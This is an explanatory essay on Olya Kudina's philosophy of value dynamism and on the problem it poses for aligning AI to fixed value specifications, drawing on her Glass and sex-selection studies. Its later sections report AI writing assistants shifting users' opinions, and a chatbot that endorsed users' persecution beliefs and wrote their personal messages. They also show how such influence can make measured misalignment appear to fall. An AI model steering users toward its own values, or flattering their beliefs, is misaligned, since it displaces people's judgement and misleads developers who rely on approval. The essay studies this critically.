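# Olya Kudina's value dynamism and the problem of aligning AI to fixed values

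## What does Kudina mean by value dynamism?

AI value alignment is the effort to make AI systems behave in accordance with human values. Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021), in *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, quote the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that people who hand a task to a machine they cannot easily interrupt had better be sure they have given it the purpose they really want. Gabriel and Ghazavi also cite the AI researcher Stuart Russell, who says alignment fails when people give machines objectives "imperfectly aligned with our own". In both accounts, the human values are already in place, and the difficulty is getting the machine to match them.

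Olya Kudina, a philosopher of technology at Delft University of Technology, argues that people's values take on new meanings as they use technologies. She called this value dynamism in her doctoral thesis at the University of Twente, *The technological mediation of morality* (2019). If she is right, people's use of an AI system could change the very values that engineers built it to follow. Kudina later reworked the material as a book, *Moral Hermeneutics and Technology* (2023). Its main cases are smart glasses, a possible method of choosing a baby's sex, and household voice assistants, so conclusions about AI alignment are inferences from her work.

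### From choices to values

Kudina starts from technological mediation, the view that technologies help shape how people perceive, act and judge. The view belongs to postphenomenology, a school that formed around the American philosopher Don Ihde and studies people's relations with particular technologies. Peter-Paul Verbeek, who supervised Kudina's doctorate, applied the view to ethics. One of his examples is the ultrasound scan in pregnancy. The image can lead expectant parents to see the fetus as a patient, or as a boy or a girl. The scan can also show signs of Down syndrome, so parents may face a decision they would not otherwise have faced.

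In Verbeek's account, the scan shapes the situation in which parents choose and how they see it. Kudina adds that a technology can also shape the meaning of the values they judge by. Applied to the scan, her claim would be that parents come to understand responsibility differently, perhaps now thinking that a responsible parent finds out in advance.

Kudina defines value dynamism broadly. It includes cases where technologies reveal the values people hold, reaffirm them, shift the emphasis between them, challenge their dominant definitions, or make room for new meanings. Revealing or reaffirming a value doesn't change it. For example, someone might encounter a new device, realise that she cares about privacy, and go on caring about it in the same way as before. Evidence of value dynamism in this broad sense is therefore not necessarily evidence that anyone's values have changed. A 2022 paper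 Kudina wrote with Ibo van de Poel uses the term more narrowly, for one of three types of value change.

Such shifts are unsurprising given Kudina's view of values, which she takes from the American pragmatist John Dewey. On this view, a value is a partly shared standard that people carry over from earlier experience and use to judge new situations. Dewey gave the example of a doctor, whose general idea of health grew out of many cases but who must still work out what health would amount to for each patient, given their medical history. Kudina thinks moral values work in much the same way. She denies that this makes them a matter of taste, since people revise them in response to real features of their surroundings. She also thinks this revision can begin without a crisis.

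### The hermeneutic lemniscate

Hermeneutics is the study of interpretation, and moral hermeneutics is Kudina's name for how people make moral sense of situations together with technologies and their culture. Her model is shaped like a lemniscate, or sideways figure of eight (∞). She built it from two older accounts that she found incomplete.

The German philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer described interpretation as a circle. People approach anything new with assumptions, the encounter revises those assumptions, and they bring the revised assumptions to the next encounter. Kudina accepts this but points out that Gadamer's circle runs directly between a person and the world, leaving out the devices through which people now encounter much of it. Ihde described how a person interprets the world through an instrument, but not how the world, as the instrument presents it, changes the person and so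 their next interpretation. Verbeek added that people and technologies constitute each other, but in Kudina's view he did not explain how this change in the person happens.

The lemniscate supplies one. It runs from the person through the technology to the social and cultural world, and back again. Kudina illustrates it with someone asking a voice assistant for the local news:

1. The person wakes the device, picks a station and phrases the request as a clear command.
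2. The device combines the request with its default settings, its databases and the user's location.
3. The news item arrives from the wider world, carrying its own messages and values.
4. The person hears it in a particular voice, often female by default, and with a particular manner, and all this affects what she makes of the news, the device and herself.

A user's interpretation of a smart speaker's answers becomes the starting point for her next request. That interpretation is stable for a while but can change. For example, parents who had used a smart speaker for bedtime stories might take it out of their child's room after hearing a news report about privacy, and the device would then mean something different to them.

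The person, the technology and the culture shape one another, so none of the three is the sole source of the values involved. The person's assumptions come partly from her culture and from earlier devices. The device embodies its designers' expectations about how people talk, and the culture determines much of what users find normal or rude. Kudina adds that the technology's position in the middle of the drawing gives it no special rank, and that an analyst can begin with any of the three.

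This works well as a list of what an explanation has to include, but it is less helpful for judging how much each part contributed. Someone who wants to claim that a device changed a value needs other evidence, because the culture may have been changing anyway. Kudina turned to empirical work for that evidence.

### Google Glass and the meanings of privacy

Google introduced Glass, a pair of glasses with a small screen and a camera, to a limited group of users in 2013. The company treated privacy as control of information. The device backed up recordings to Google's servers, and the wearer decided who to share them with. Kudina wanted to see whether people discussing Glass understood privacy the same way.

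Few people owned Glass, so she studied YouTube comments about it. She chose a satirical video by the technology site Mashable, under two minutes long, about how to avoid being a "Glasshole". It had 2,064 comments in spring 2014, when she did the research. She read them by hand, removed spam, promotion and one-word reactions, and kept the 96 that concerned uses of Glass. She coded these for recurring concerns and counted a concern as a theme if it came up at least ten times, though she also gave weight to single comments that fitted no pattern.

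Control of information turned up, but as one meaning among several. Kudina describes four others in detail:

- **Privacy of communication.** Someone talking to a wearer cannot tell whether he is listening, reading a message or recording. One commenter called wearable internet "probably the nail in the coffin of social grace".
- **Limited access to the self.** Another did not want a wearer walking into the sauna at the gym, and remembered how irritating it had been in 1990 when people made phone calls in the grocery queue.
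- **Privacy of experience and memories.** Some objected to people posting everything they did. Kudina reads this as a wish to keep hold of the experience itself.
- **Privacy in public places.** People expect strangers on the street to look past them, and a camera at eye level removes that assurance.

Most of these worries belong to the people around the wearer, and letting the wearer decide what to share does nothing for them. The study therefore gives decent support to the claim that a single definition of privacy, chosen in advance by the manufacturer, left out much of what people cared about.

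The study does not establish whether Glass changed what privacy meant to anyone, because the comments come from one short period and there is no earlier record of what the same people thought. Kudina writes that the commenters exposed tacit understandings they already had, as well as reviewing them, and some of the scholarship she cites on anonymity in public predates Glass by a decade. The remark about the grocery queue is perhaps the best hint of change over time, since phoning in a queue bothers far fewer people now, but it is one person's recollection. The result also depends a good deal on Kudina's interpretation, since commenters did not always mention privacy and she inferred from context that it was at stake. She calls the study exploratory and does not present it as representative.

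### Seven interviews about a sex selection chip

For her second study, Kudina chose a technology that nobody had used. Researchers in the Netherlands had developed a small chip for analysing sperm. In principle, an adapted version could separate sperm carrying an X chromosome from the slightly lighter sperm carrying a Y, which might let people choose a child's sex cheaply and at home. The developers did not support that use, and many countries forbid sex selection without a medical reason.

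Kudina interviewed seven adults who were born and lived in the Netherlands, four men and three women aged 26 to 56, from four provinces. She used Interpretative Phenomenological Analysis, a method from psychology for studying closely how individuals make sense of an experience. The researcher holds long, loosely structured interviews, transcribes them word for word, rereads each several times, and gradually moves from the participant's own terms to an interpretation before comparing cases. Verbeek had recommended conversation analysis, which focuses on how speakers take turns and assign responsibility, but Kudina decided she needed a method more concerned with what people said. Samples of ten or fewer are normal for this kind of work, but the group should be fairly homogeneous, and her participants had little in common beyond being Dutch.

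She found five themes. All seven participants talked about good parenthood, and most connected it with accepting whatever child arrives. Six discussed how sex, gender and culture are connected, and worried that parents who had picked a girl would expect a certain sort of girl. The other themes were pressure towards a perfect life, the value of naturalness, and liberalism.

The discussion of liberalism best shows how the participants reasoned. Most described Dutch society as one that leaves personal decisions to individuals, and three compared the chip with assisted dying. Matthias and Hendriks (both pseudonyms) saw a difference, because a person who asks to die decides about his own life, while parents using the chip decide for someone who does not exist yet. Hendriks concluded that a liberal society need not permit everything. Paul thought that if assisted dying was allowed, the chip should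 be too. Lucy found it hard to forbid the chip to people who really wanted it, but believed that parents should have as little choice as possible about the child they get.

Kudina takes this as people rearticulating the value of liberalism in response to a new technology. A sceptic could reply that Hendriks has applied an old value, the right to decide about one's own life, to a new case without changing its meaning. The two readings are hard to separate on Dewey's view that people settle what a value means largely by applying it. His view is consistent, but it lets new applications of a value count rather easily as value dynamism.

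The most striking example in the interviews is about dairy cows rather than the chip. Hendriks's parents, devout Christians with a dairy farm, at first refused to use sex selection on their cows because it would interfere with God's plan. But a dairy farm makes its money from females, and male calves kept arriving, sometimes three in a row. The parents tried sex selection for one cow, then for two, and slowly it became acceptable. Kudina presents this as an exceptionally clear illustration of moral hermeneutics, in which the technology led the family to a new balance between faith, naturalness and profit. She may be right, but the parents may also have kept their old beliefs and given in to the cost, and we can't tell which from their son's amused retelling.

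Ninety-six comments and seven interviews are enough to show that some people reason in these ways, and to raise considerations that a designer or regulator would have missed, but not to show how common the reasoning is or whether it lasts. What people think about a chip that isn't on sale may also differ from what they would do if they could buy it. One participant, Melanie, said that in twenty years she might find choosing a boy or a girl completely normal and be surprised that she had ever objected.

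Kudina writes that her approach offers "a modest and empirically informed type of anticipation", not "generalizing predictions" about a technology's effect on society. She intends it to help with what she calls the ethical variant of the Collingridge dilemma, in which people judge a technology either before they know its effect on their values or after it has changed them. A few well-described cases are useful for that purpose, but an argument that AI systems in general will shift the values people give them needs stronger evidence.

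### Voice assistants

Of Kudina's early cases, voice assistants such as Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant are the closest to conversational AI. In TU Delft OPEN Publishing's profile *Olya Kudina*, she recalls noticing during her doctorate that these devices affected how families talked to each other and how small children began to speak. She calls them a constant background presence "that is not neutral". 4TU's profile, also titled *Olya Kudina*, lists communication, courtesy, respect and privacy among the values she has studied in relation to voice assistants.

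Her chapter on the subject is conceptual and draws on other people's studies. On perceptions, Kudina cites a 2019 UNESCO report which argued that female-voiced assistants that answer insults playfully reinforce an image of women as servile. On actions, she describes owners who unplug the speaker for part of the day, or fit it with a cover that plays white noise into it until they say a word they have chosen. This lets them keep both the device and their privacy, whereas people in the public debate tended to treat the two as alternatives.

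Her claim about values concerns good communication, and the evidence for it is mixed. Assistants respond best to short commands and often mishear people with accents, and one study she cites found that non-native speakers blamed their own English and began planning their sentences in advance. This is a change in how people speak to a machine, but it is less clear whether it carries over to what they expect of each other. Another of her sources found that adults who barked orders at an assistant were no less polite to other people. The researchers suspected that children, whose habits are less settled, might pick up worse manners from the device. In 2018, Amazon piloted a children's version of its speaker that encouraged them to say "please".

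## How does a new interpretation become a lasting change in values?

Kudina's early studies left open whether a new understanding of a value lasts. She took up that question with Ibo van de Poel, a professor of ethics and technology at Delft, in *Understanding Technology-Induced Value Change* (Van de Poel and Kudina, 2022). They distinguish reinterpretations that apply only in one situation from those that people carry into the next.

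### From an immediate reaction to a general standard

Dewey used the word "value" for three things, and van de Poel and Kudina rely on all three in their account. An immediate value is a reaction that comes before any thought, such as wincing at an old photo of oneself online. Dewey thought there was nothing to argue about in such reactions, since they "just occur". A value as the result of inquiry is what people bring about after asking whether they ought to value something. Dewey counted acting on the judgement as part of the judgement, so this kind of value includes a change in the world as well as an opinion. A generalised value is an abstract standard that people bring to each new case as a hypothesis, as a doctor does with a general idea of health.

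Van de Poel and Kudina reserve the word "value" for the general standard. They then describe how a technology can lead people to change it. The growth of the internet gives an example of each step:

1. The technology creates an indeterminate situation, Dewey's term for one that feels unsettled before anyone can say what the problem is. Old photos and criminal records stay one search away, indefinitely.
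2. Some people react badly. A school dismisses a teacher over an old Facebook photo with alcohol bottles in it, and this feels wrong.
3. The reaction clashes with a generalised value, in this case the early internet's ideal of remembering everything.
4. The clash sets off an inquiry. People work out what the problem is, try a solution and see whether it helps. They may ask a company to take a page down, or go to court.
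5. The old value may come out of this with a new meaning, or a new value may appear.

If the reaction and the general standard agree, there is probably no inquiry. A solution that works may create another unsettled situation, so the process can start again.

Van de Poel and Kudina say that technology creates the conditions for value change but "does not directly cause value change", which also depends on how people interpret their situation. The unsettled situation exists whatever anyone thinks of it, but it affects values only if somebody feels uneasy and thinks the matter through. The account therefore avoids technological determinism, but it also predicts rather little, because the same device could lead to a new value in one country and no change in another, and both outcomes would fit.

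### Four slices of bread

Their main example, which doesn't involve technology, is about Jane, who is very hungry and about to have lunch with her brother Bob. They have only four slices of bread. Her first impulse is to eat all four, but that would violate her general idea of justice. She thinks about how hungry each of them is and decides that she may take three, since in Bob's place she would have been happy with one.

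If Jane's conclusion applies only to this lunch, van de Poel and Kudina call it value dynamism. The general standard stays the same, so by their definition of a value, no value has changed yet. Kudina's book uses the term more broadly.

Value adaptation requires repeated experiences like the one at lunch. Suppose Jane keeps finding that need matters more than equal shares, for other goods as well as bread, and other people keep reaching the same conclusion in their own lives. The shared meaning of justice may eventually move from equal shares towards shares according to need, though the older meaning can survive beside the newer one. People may also give a value more or less weight without changing its meaning. This seems to have happened early in the Covid-19 pandemic, when health and safety became more important relative to privacy and economic welfare, though that shift later partly reversed.

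To explain how a value emerges, van de Poel and Kudina imagine a society without any notion of justice. Whoever has the bread eats it and the others get angry. But the same person may have bread one day and none the next, and people find that sharing works better for everyone. At first sharing is a local fix, which van de Poel and Kudina call a proto-value. It becomes a value when people have met enough similar situations to start using it elsewhere.

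Van de Poel and Kudina argue that people do not already need a value to notice that something is wrong, because unease is enough to begin with. People will then try the values they have, but those may not help.

On this account, a reinterpretation lasts when many people in similar situations keep arriving at it. That is plausible, though van de Poel and Kudina do not say how many people it takes or how a conclusion spreads from one group to another. In their best technological example, courts did much to spread the new interpretation.

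### Sorting real cases

One example is the right to be forgotten, which people in Europe gained in 2014 after a case against Google. It lets them demand the removal of online material that misrepresents them. Van de Poel and Kudina classify this as value adaptation because many separate disputes together produced a general change.

They admit that one could classify the case differently. Forgetting is nearly the opposite of the value it challenged, which suggests that a new value emerged. But a British law of 1974 already allowed some offenders' convictions to be disregarded after a period of rehabilitation, so perhaps people only reinterpreted an established value for the internet. A reviewer of the paper pointed this out.

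Van de Poel and Kudina use sustainability as their example of the emergence of a new value. Plato worried about the damage that farming and mining did to the land, and the term dates from German forestry in 1713. But they argue that sustainability became a widely shared standard only in the twentieth century, after the atomic bombings, the indiscriminate use of pesticides and the Chernobyl explosion. In their view, no existing value could deal alone with a worldwide conflict between development and conservation. This is a reasonable case for calling the value new, but someone who sees it as an old concern on a larger scale would call the change adaptation.

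In *Understanding technology-induced value change* (2022), his summary of the paper, van de Poel also describes explainability as a "(somewhat) new value" that people articulated because machine learning systems were opaque. The "somewhat" seems right, since patients and citizens expected reasons from doctors and officials long before machine learning.

These disputes over labels don't weaken the account much, since van de Poel and Kudina say that their cases only roughly match the types. The distinction is still useful to designers, because an old list of values would omit an emergent value altogether but include an adapted value with an out-of-date meaning.

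### Does change need unease and inquiry?

Another philosopher of technology, Swierstra (2013), describes the process differently in *Nanotechnology and Technomoral Change*. He also starts from Dewey but focuses mainly on routines. He thinks morality works best when nobody notices it. If someone has to deliberate about whether to kill an annoying colleague, for example, something has already gone wrong. New technology unsettles these routines and turns "cold" morality into "hot" ethical argument, which may or may not cool into new routines.

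Swierstra identifies several ways a new interpretation can become a lasting change in values. A technology can give people new abilities that bring new duties, much as someone who learns to swim may become obliged to rescue a drowning person. It can also remove the penalty that kept a norm in force. The result is often ambiguous, as with a capsule of artificial blood he describes that lets a bride appear to be a virgin. She escapes the norm of virginity but also publicly confirms it.

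Van de Poel and Kudina regard their account as a more precise version of Swierstra's. In a paper they wrote with Philip Nickel, a philosopher at Eindhoven, they are more critical. Nickel, Kudina and van de Poel (2022), in *Moral Uncertainty in Technomoral Change*, raise three objections to explaining moral disruption by changed routines:

- People can change their routines without any upheaval, as they do when they move from the country to the city.
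- A technology can cause upheaval before anyone has used it. The sex selection chip is one of their examples.
- New norms can grow up alongside the old ones without replacing them, and the trouble then comes from having no common standard.

They think the missing element is moral uncertainty, in which people do not know which values apply or how to apply them. The history of brain death is an example. From the 1950s, ventilators could keep the hearts of some patients beating when their brains showed no activity. In 1957, anaesthesiologists asked Pope Pius XII for guidance. He left the definition of death to the doctors, and two American newspapers drew opposite conclusions from his answer. A Harvard committee proposed criteria for brain death in 1968, after years of separate inquiries by neurologists and transplant surgeons. These doctors needed a new concept before they could settle on a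 new rule.

Nickel (2020), in *Disruptive Innovation and Moral Uncertainty*, had already argued that this kind of uncertainty can harm people, because someone who doesn't know her obligations can't properly act on them. He suspects that many people escape the discomfort by clinging to old norms or rushing to adopt new ones, so that uncertainty looks like controversy. Van de Poel and Kudina don't think uncertainty is necessary for values to change. A clash between immediate reactions and a general standard may be enough, even if it appears only as controversy. Nickel (2024), in *A Pluralistic Model of Technology-Driven Value Change*, adds that different groups' values may change in different directions, which makes it harder to say what a whole society now values.

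The philosophers John Danaher and Henrik Skaug Sætra depart further from Dewey. They list six mechanisms by which technology changes morality. It can change the options people have, how hard those options are to choose, the relationships people can form, what people in a relationship expect of each other, who has more power, and how people perceive a situation. A reply to them, *Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change* (2025), adds that these effects work through concepts such as brain death.

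In *Why Values are Always Apt for Technological Disruption*, a post on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions, Danaher argues that values are never really settled. People always disagree about what a value means and how it ranks against others, and a technology can shift opinion by making one version of a value easier to achieve. For example, early evidence suggested that generative AI helps less skilled workers most, which would make equality of opportunity look more attainable. If AI replaces workers instead, people may turn towards equality of outcome.

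Several of these mechanisms need neither unease nor inquiry. If a service is convenient enough, its users may come to rank privacy a little lower each year without thinking about it. This doesn't refute Van de Poel and Kudina, who claim only to describe one of the main routes to value change, but their account handles changes of this kind badly. Nickel and colleagues concede something similar about social media. They suspect that it disrupts morality by bypassing inquiry, because it divides people into groups that argue with each other but no longer look for an answer together.

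### Explaining a change and justifying it

A change in values that comes about through inquiry has had at least some scrutiny, but it may still be undesirable. Van de Poel (2022), in *Understanding value change*, distinguishes descriptive accounts, which explain why people's values changed, from normative accounts, which judge whether the change was desirable or ask whether moral values themselves can change.

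Van de Poel's example is the contraceptive pill in the Netherlands. When the pill arrived in the early 1960s, public sexual morality was conservative, though many individuals' own values had probably begun to shift. A public norm can outlast private support for it because people act on what they think others believe. Dutch family doctors had been reluctant to prescribe contraceptives because they were unreliable, and doctors feared adding to the number of abortions. The pill was reliable, which removed this concern. Women could also take it for reasons unrelated to casual sex, which made it less of a taboo, and by 1976 about 40% of them were using it. The condom had existed for centuries without a comparable effect. Van de Poel concludes that the pill made a difference because of these features and because a generational change was already under way.

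Someone could accept this whole explanation and still welcome the new sexual morality, deplore it or think it morally neutral. The explanation has some bearing on whether the change was good, since people may have had good reasons for changing their minds, but it doesn't settle the question. Van de Poel also doubts that the pill changed what is morally acceptable, rather than just what people believe is acceptable. He suggests treating value change as a change in justified beliefs about what is valuable, where new experience can provide the justification.

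This is in slight tension with the paper van de Poel wrote with Kudina, in which they treat values as tools that people have made and contrast them with eternal truths. If a value is a tool, it seems more natural to ask how well it works than whether it is true.

### Is a value better if it settles the situation?

The philosopher David Hume pointed out that we can't derive what ought to be the case from what is the case alone. A critic could raise this objection to any pragmatist account of value change. For example, even if people now understand privacy differently, it doesn't follow that they should.

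Dewey has a good answer to the simplest form of the charge. He held that desiring a thing "only raises the question of its desirability". People answer that question by acting on a value and seeing what happens, and one value is better than another if it does more to resolve the unsettled situation. Van de Poel and Kudina stress that success depends to a large extent on the external world, which Dewey expressed by saying that values have an objective referent. If Jane's way of dividing the bread leaves Bob faint with hunger, it has failed, whatever she thinks of it.

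This constraint rules out the view that any change in values is as good as any other. But suppose that Jane takes three slices every day, and that Bob gets used to it and stops minding. Dewey could say that the situation is still unresolved because Bob is underfed, but he would have to assume that Bob's health counts, which is also a value. Van de Poel and Kudina accept that people use values to judge whether they have resolved a situation, and that these values may themselves change during the inquiry. A group could therefore pass the test by lowering its standards.

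Their best defence is that people can check a result against their other values, their earlier judgements and other people's judgements. They say Jane would do well to include Bob in her inquiry instead of deciding for him. That would catch many bad solutions, but the reason for asking Bob doesn't come from the peaceful lunch.

Dewey's standard therefore answers the charge only in part. It gives people a way to test a value once they have agreed on whose interests matter and what counts as harm, but it doesn't derive those agreements from the facts. A pragmatist may fairly reply that no ethical theory starts from nothing. Even so, people who no longer feel uneasy about a technology may have solved the problem or just got used to it, so their lack of unease is weak evidence that their new values are better.

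## Why would changing values be a problem for AI alignment?

Kudina's own criticism of fixed lists of values is about technology design in general. Her main example is Value Sensitive Design, Batya Friedman and colleagues' method for building human values into technology. Designers identify the people and values a product affects, study how those values appear in practice, and then build something that supports them. Friedman and colleagues recommended twelve values to consider, including autonomy, trust and calmness, and later added courtesy. They called the list tentative, but Kudina objects that they also gave these values a special claim on designers' attention. As a result, designers tend to start from the list and have less reason to discover what else people care about.

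In Value Sensitive Design, designers identify values and then build them into a product. Kudina thinks values also take shape as people use the product. Her example is privacy, which designers usually define as control over information and protect through informed consent. A consent form is easy to build, but it does little for the bystanders who worried about Google Glass. She accepts that designers need concrete requirements, and she would keep Value Sensitive Design but add studies of how people use a technology or imagine using it. Those studies take time and training, and she leaves it to designers to decide when they are worth doing.

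### The entity trap

Kudina extended this criticism with Marianne Boenink, a healthcare ethicist. *Values in responsible research and innovation* (Boenink and Kudina, 2020) examines two ways of bringing society's values into research. Researchers can take the values from political documents such as European treaties, or they can ask the people an innovation will affect. Boenink and Kudina think both approaches encourage an "entity trap", in which people treat values as ready-made things that only need collecting.

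They argue that values come out of the activity of valuing, much of which is habit. Someone who drives to work every day doesn't decide each morning that comfort matters more than sustainability. She may have started driving because there was no suitable public transport. An AI system that learned her values from her behaviour could easily record a preference for comfort and miss the reason she drives.

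The entity view also limits what people can do about conflicts between values. If privacy and safety have fixed meanings, people can only rank them or trade one off against the other. People may find an interpretation that eases the conflict if the meanings can change.

Boenink and Kudina think a list of principles can be crucial for setting minimum moral requirements, and they admit that their own approach is slow and yields results that are hard to generalise. They speak well of AI4People, a European project that proposed five principles for AI in 2018, partly because its authors called their recommendations a "living document". Their criticism therefore applies mainly to people who treat a list as finished.

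### Judging too early or too late

In 1980, David Collingridge described a dilemma about controlling technology. While a technology is new, people can still change it but don't know what it will do to society. By the time they know, the technology is so widespread that it is hard to change.

In the ethical Collingridge dilemma that Kudina describes, the standards people use to judge a technology also change. Someone assessing mobile phones before they spread would have relied on norms about private conversation in public that phones were about to weaken, while someone assessing them now relies on norms that phones helped to form.

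An AI developer has the same difficulty. People's answers to a survey about their values may differ before the developer releases a system and after they have lived with it, and it isn't obvious which answers the developer should use.

Kudina considers two existing responses to the dilemma. Swierstra and colleagues write scenarios about how morality and technology might change together. She finds these scenarios useful for provoking reflection, but speculative. Van de Poel would treat the introduction of a technology as a social experiment and regulate it accordingly. Kudina replies that responsible experimenters still need some idea of how people's standards may develop. She intends studies like hers of Glass and the sex selection chip to provide that idea.

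### From changing values to misaligned systems

Kudina and van de Poel (2024), in *A sociotechnical system perspective on AI*, apply this view to AI in general. They regard an AI system as a combination of technology, people and social rules in which some of the technical parts can also adapt to their surroundings. If a government agency uses an algorithm to look for welfare fraud, engineers can choose among several measures of fairness, some of which conflict. Whether the agency treats people fairly also depends on whether officials may depart from the algorithm's advice and whether citizens can appeal. Kudina and van de Poel add that technologies help shape "the meaning of the values themselves", and they advise designers not to rely on general principles or fairness measures alone.

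The following argument about alignment is an inference from this view:

1. Developers align an AI system to a fixed value specification, which reflects what certain people valued at a certain time and what they meant by it.
2. The meaning and relative importance of people's values can change afterwards.
3. Using the system is one of the things that can change them.
4. The specification affects how the system behaves, and so affects the direction in which it influences its users.
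5. Developers check alignment by comparing the system's behaviour with the specification, or with what users now approve of.
6. A system can therefore pass the check while serving values that people no longer hold, or because it has moved people towards its specification.

Kudina's work supports the claim that values can change, and gives some reason to expect that using AI will change them. It provides much less evidence about the direction of that change. Many people who commented on Google Glass objected to what Google's definition of privacy left out, so a fixed specification of values may provoke resistance as well as agreement. The argument's most worrying conclusion depends on whether users drift towards a system's values, which is an empirical question.

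The argument covers three failures. In the simplest, the specification goes out of date, which can happen even if the system influences no one. For example, a privacy guideline from before 2014 might well have omitted the right to be forgotten. Developers can fix this by asking people again, if they remember to and the system is still easy to change.

A system can also change its users' values, so that they come to want what it already provides. Asking them again what they value doesn't solve this, because their new answers will favour the system.

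Finally, one meaning of a value can crowd out others. People mean several things by privacy, and a specification may include only one of them. If many people use the same system, the other meanings may fade even if the average user hardly moves. Switching to a competitor might not help much. *IssueBench* (2025) combined 3,916 templates for writing requests with 212 political issues, each framed in three ways, to make about 2.5 million prompts. The models it tested had strikingly similar biases on the great majority of issues, but this doesn't show how the models affect people. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024) describes an earlier experiment that offers more direct evidence, in which Indian authors who wrote with an AI system produced more generic or exoticised descriptions of Indian festivals and food. The change was in their writing, though, and they may still have thought about the festivals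 as before.

### A falling score from a system that never changed

A change in users' values could mislead a developer, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose views about privacy and convenience lie on a scale from 0, where privacy always takes priority, to 1, where convenience always does. Users' views average 0.40, and the system stays at 0.60, so the gap is 0.20.

Suppose also that each round of use closes a tenth of the remaining gap between users and the system. Users move to 0.42 after one round and to 0.438 after two. After *n* rounds the gap is 0.20 × 0.9ⁿ. After ten rounds the gap is about 0.07 and users are at about 0.53, so measured misalignment has fallen by 65% even though the system hasn't changed.

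The system is exactly as far from users' original values as before, though a developer who saw only the falling gap might take it as a sign of good engineering. Nothing necessarily went wrong, since users may have learned that they had been too cautious about privacy. But the score would be the same if the system had worn them down.

In the model, it also matters which failure has occurred, because that affects whether a new survey would warn the developer. If users had moved from 0.40 to 0.30 for reasons unrelated to the system, the survey would have shown the gap growing from 0.20 to 0.30. When the system itself moves users towards 0.60, the survey shows the gap shrinking, which looks like an improvement.

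To illustrate crowding out, suppose there are two groups of users, one starting at 0.20 and the other at 0.50, and the system influences both at the same rate. After ten rounds they are at about 0.46 and 0.57. The gap between them has shrunk from 0.30 to about 0.10, so much of their disagreement has disappeared without the groups arguing about it.

The model assumes steady movement towards the system and no other influences, which is unlikely. It also represents only how much weight people give a value. Someone could stay at 0.40 while coming to think of privacy as only control of data. Kudina mostly studies changes of that kind, which this scale does not measure.

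### Do alignment researchers treat values as fixed?

Many alignment researchers know that values change. In *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) reviewed 172 papers, mostly from computer science and published up to November 2023, and coded 85 of them in full. They conclude that value alignment is "an ongoing process between humans and autonomous agents". They also discuss "value dynamism", but use the term for any change over time in the values that matter to a system.

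McKinlay and colleagues distinguish value changes by speed. A care robot may need to apply values differently as it moves from a patient's room to a relative's. A social media user who once wanted entertainment may later want to protect her mental health, and the recommendation system should then adjust. A whole society's values change over years or centuries, as when duelling stopped being an acceptable way to defend one's honour. For these slow changes, they recommend keeping systems easy to alter or replace.

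They also report that some researchers worry about AI systems altering human values, so the idea of a moved target isn't new to the field either. One of their main remedies is to regularly reassess what users and other affected people want. That should work when a specification has gone out of date, but in the invented example it would lead the developer to record 0.53 as what users want.

Other reviewers are more critical of the usual practice. Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, examined 94 papers and found that most never define values and use preferences as a stand-in. Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Constructing Alignment*, object that most current research treats alignment as a static property that developers set before anyone uses the system. These findings are compatible with the review by McKinlay and colleagues, because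 its definition of alignment as a process is partly a proposal for how researchers should think. "Static" seems a fair description of many technical methods, but not of the field as a whole.

OpenAI's Model Spec is a useful test because it is a public, written description of how the company wants its models to behave, and the company revises it. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* on OpenAI's alignment blog, call it a "living document" that changes with feedback and new cases. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need to understand human intentions and values because their instructions won't cover every situation.

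The new version of OpenAI's Model Spec leaves much open to interpretation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI added guidance on using context to understand what people want, and a default of following relevant social norms. That default can require different behavior as the norms change, even if nobody edits the text. OpenAI says its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec, and that it will improve both as it learns from research, use and feedback.

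OpenAI also tries to limit how far a model may act on its own view of people's values. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that a model undermines human agency if it "privately decides" what a person truly wants or which path society should take in the future. The model may point out that a user could regret an angry email, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of the user's eventual decision as a decision already made. Mowshowitz considers the new Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice.

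A specification that OpenAI revises in this way is fixed only between revisions, so the argument applies to it less strongly than to a list that never changes. The rule against private decisions should help against a model that tries to improve people's values for them. It does less to prevent gradual, unintended influence, and some of the feedback that guides each revision comes from people who already use the models.

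### Have AI systems changed what people value?

The best-known early experiment on AI and opinion is in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023). The researchers asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society, and gave some of them a writing assistant set up to favour one side. The assistant shifted both the opinions in the posts, as assessed by 500 independent judges, and the opinions the writers gave in a survey afterwards. Because the researchers chose the assistant's slant, the experiment is good evidence that a system can move users in a direction built into it.

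Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied ordinary use instead, searching 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for patterns that might disempower the user. In some conversations, Claude endorsed a user's belief that others were persecuting them, or passed firm moral judgement on a third person. In others, it wrote whole personal messages on matters involving the user's values, and users appeared to send them word for word. Severe cases made up fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but they were considerably more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. Conversations with the potential to disempower users also became more common over time.

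Sharma and colleagues found that users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential for disempowerment. This matters for alignment because developers often use people's approval as a sign of what they value. If people approve of the conversations that do most to replace their own judgement, training an AI for approval may produce more of them. Sharma and colleagues say only that the ratings may point to a tension between what users prefer in the short term and their long-term empowerment. They measured potential for harm in conversations, so we can't infer from their results what the users valued a month later.

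Arzberger and colleagues studied alignment from the user's side. Twelve people who used language models for research kept diaries of moments when a response didn't fit what seemed right or important to them. They then met in four workshops of about three hours each to discuss which values had been at risk and what they would like to do about it. They mostly experienced misalignment as unexpected answers, or as breakdowns in a task or in social expectations, and seldom as a violation of an abstract ethical principle. Some wanted better ways to adjust the model, and some saw declining to use it as a way of responding. The participants came from the researchers' own academic networks, so the results are suggestive at most. They show that users can notice a clash with their values, which is some protection against drifting towards the system's, but they don't show anyone's values changing.

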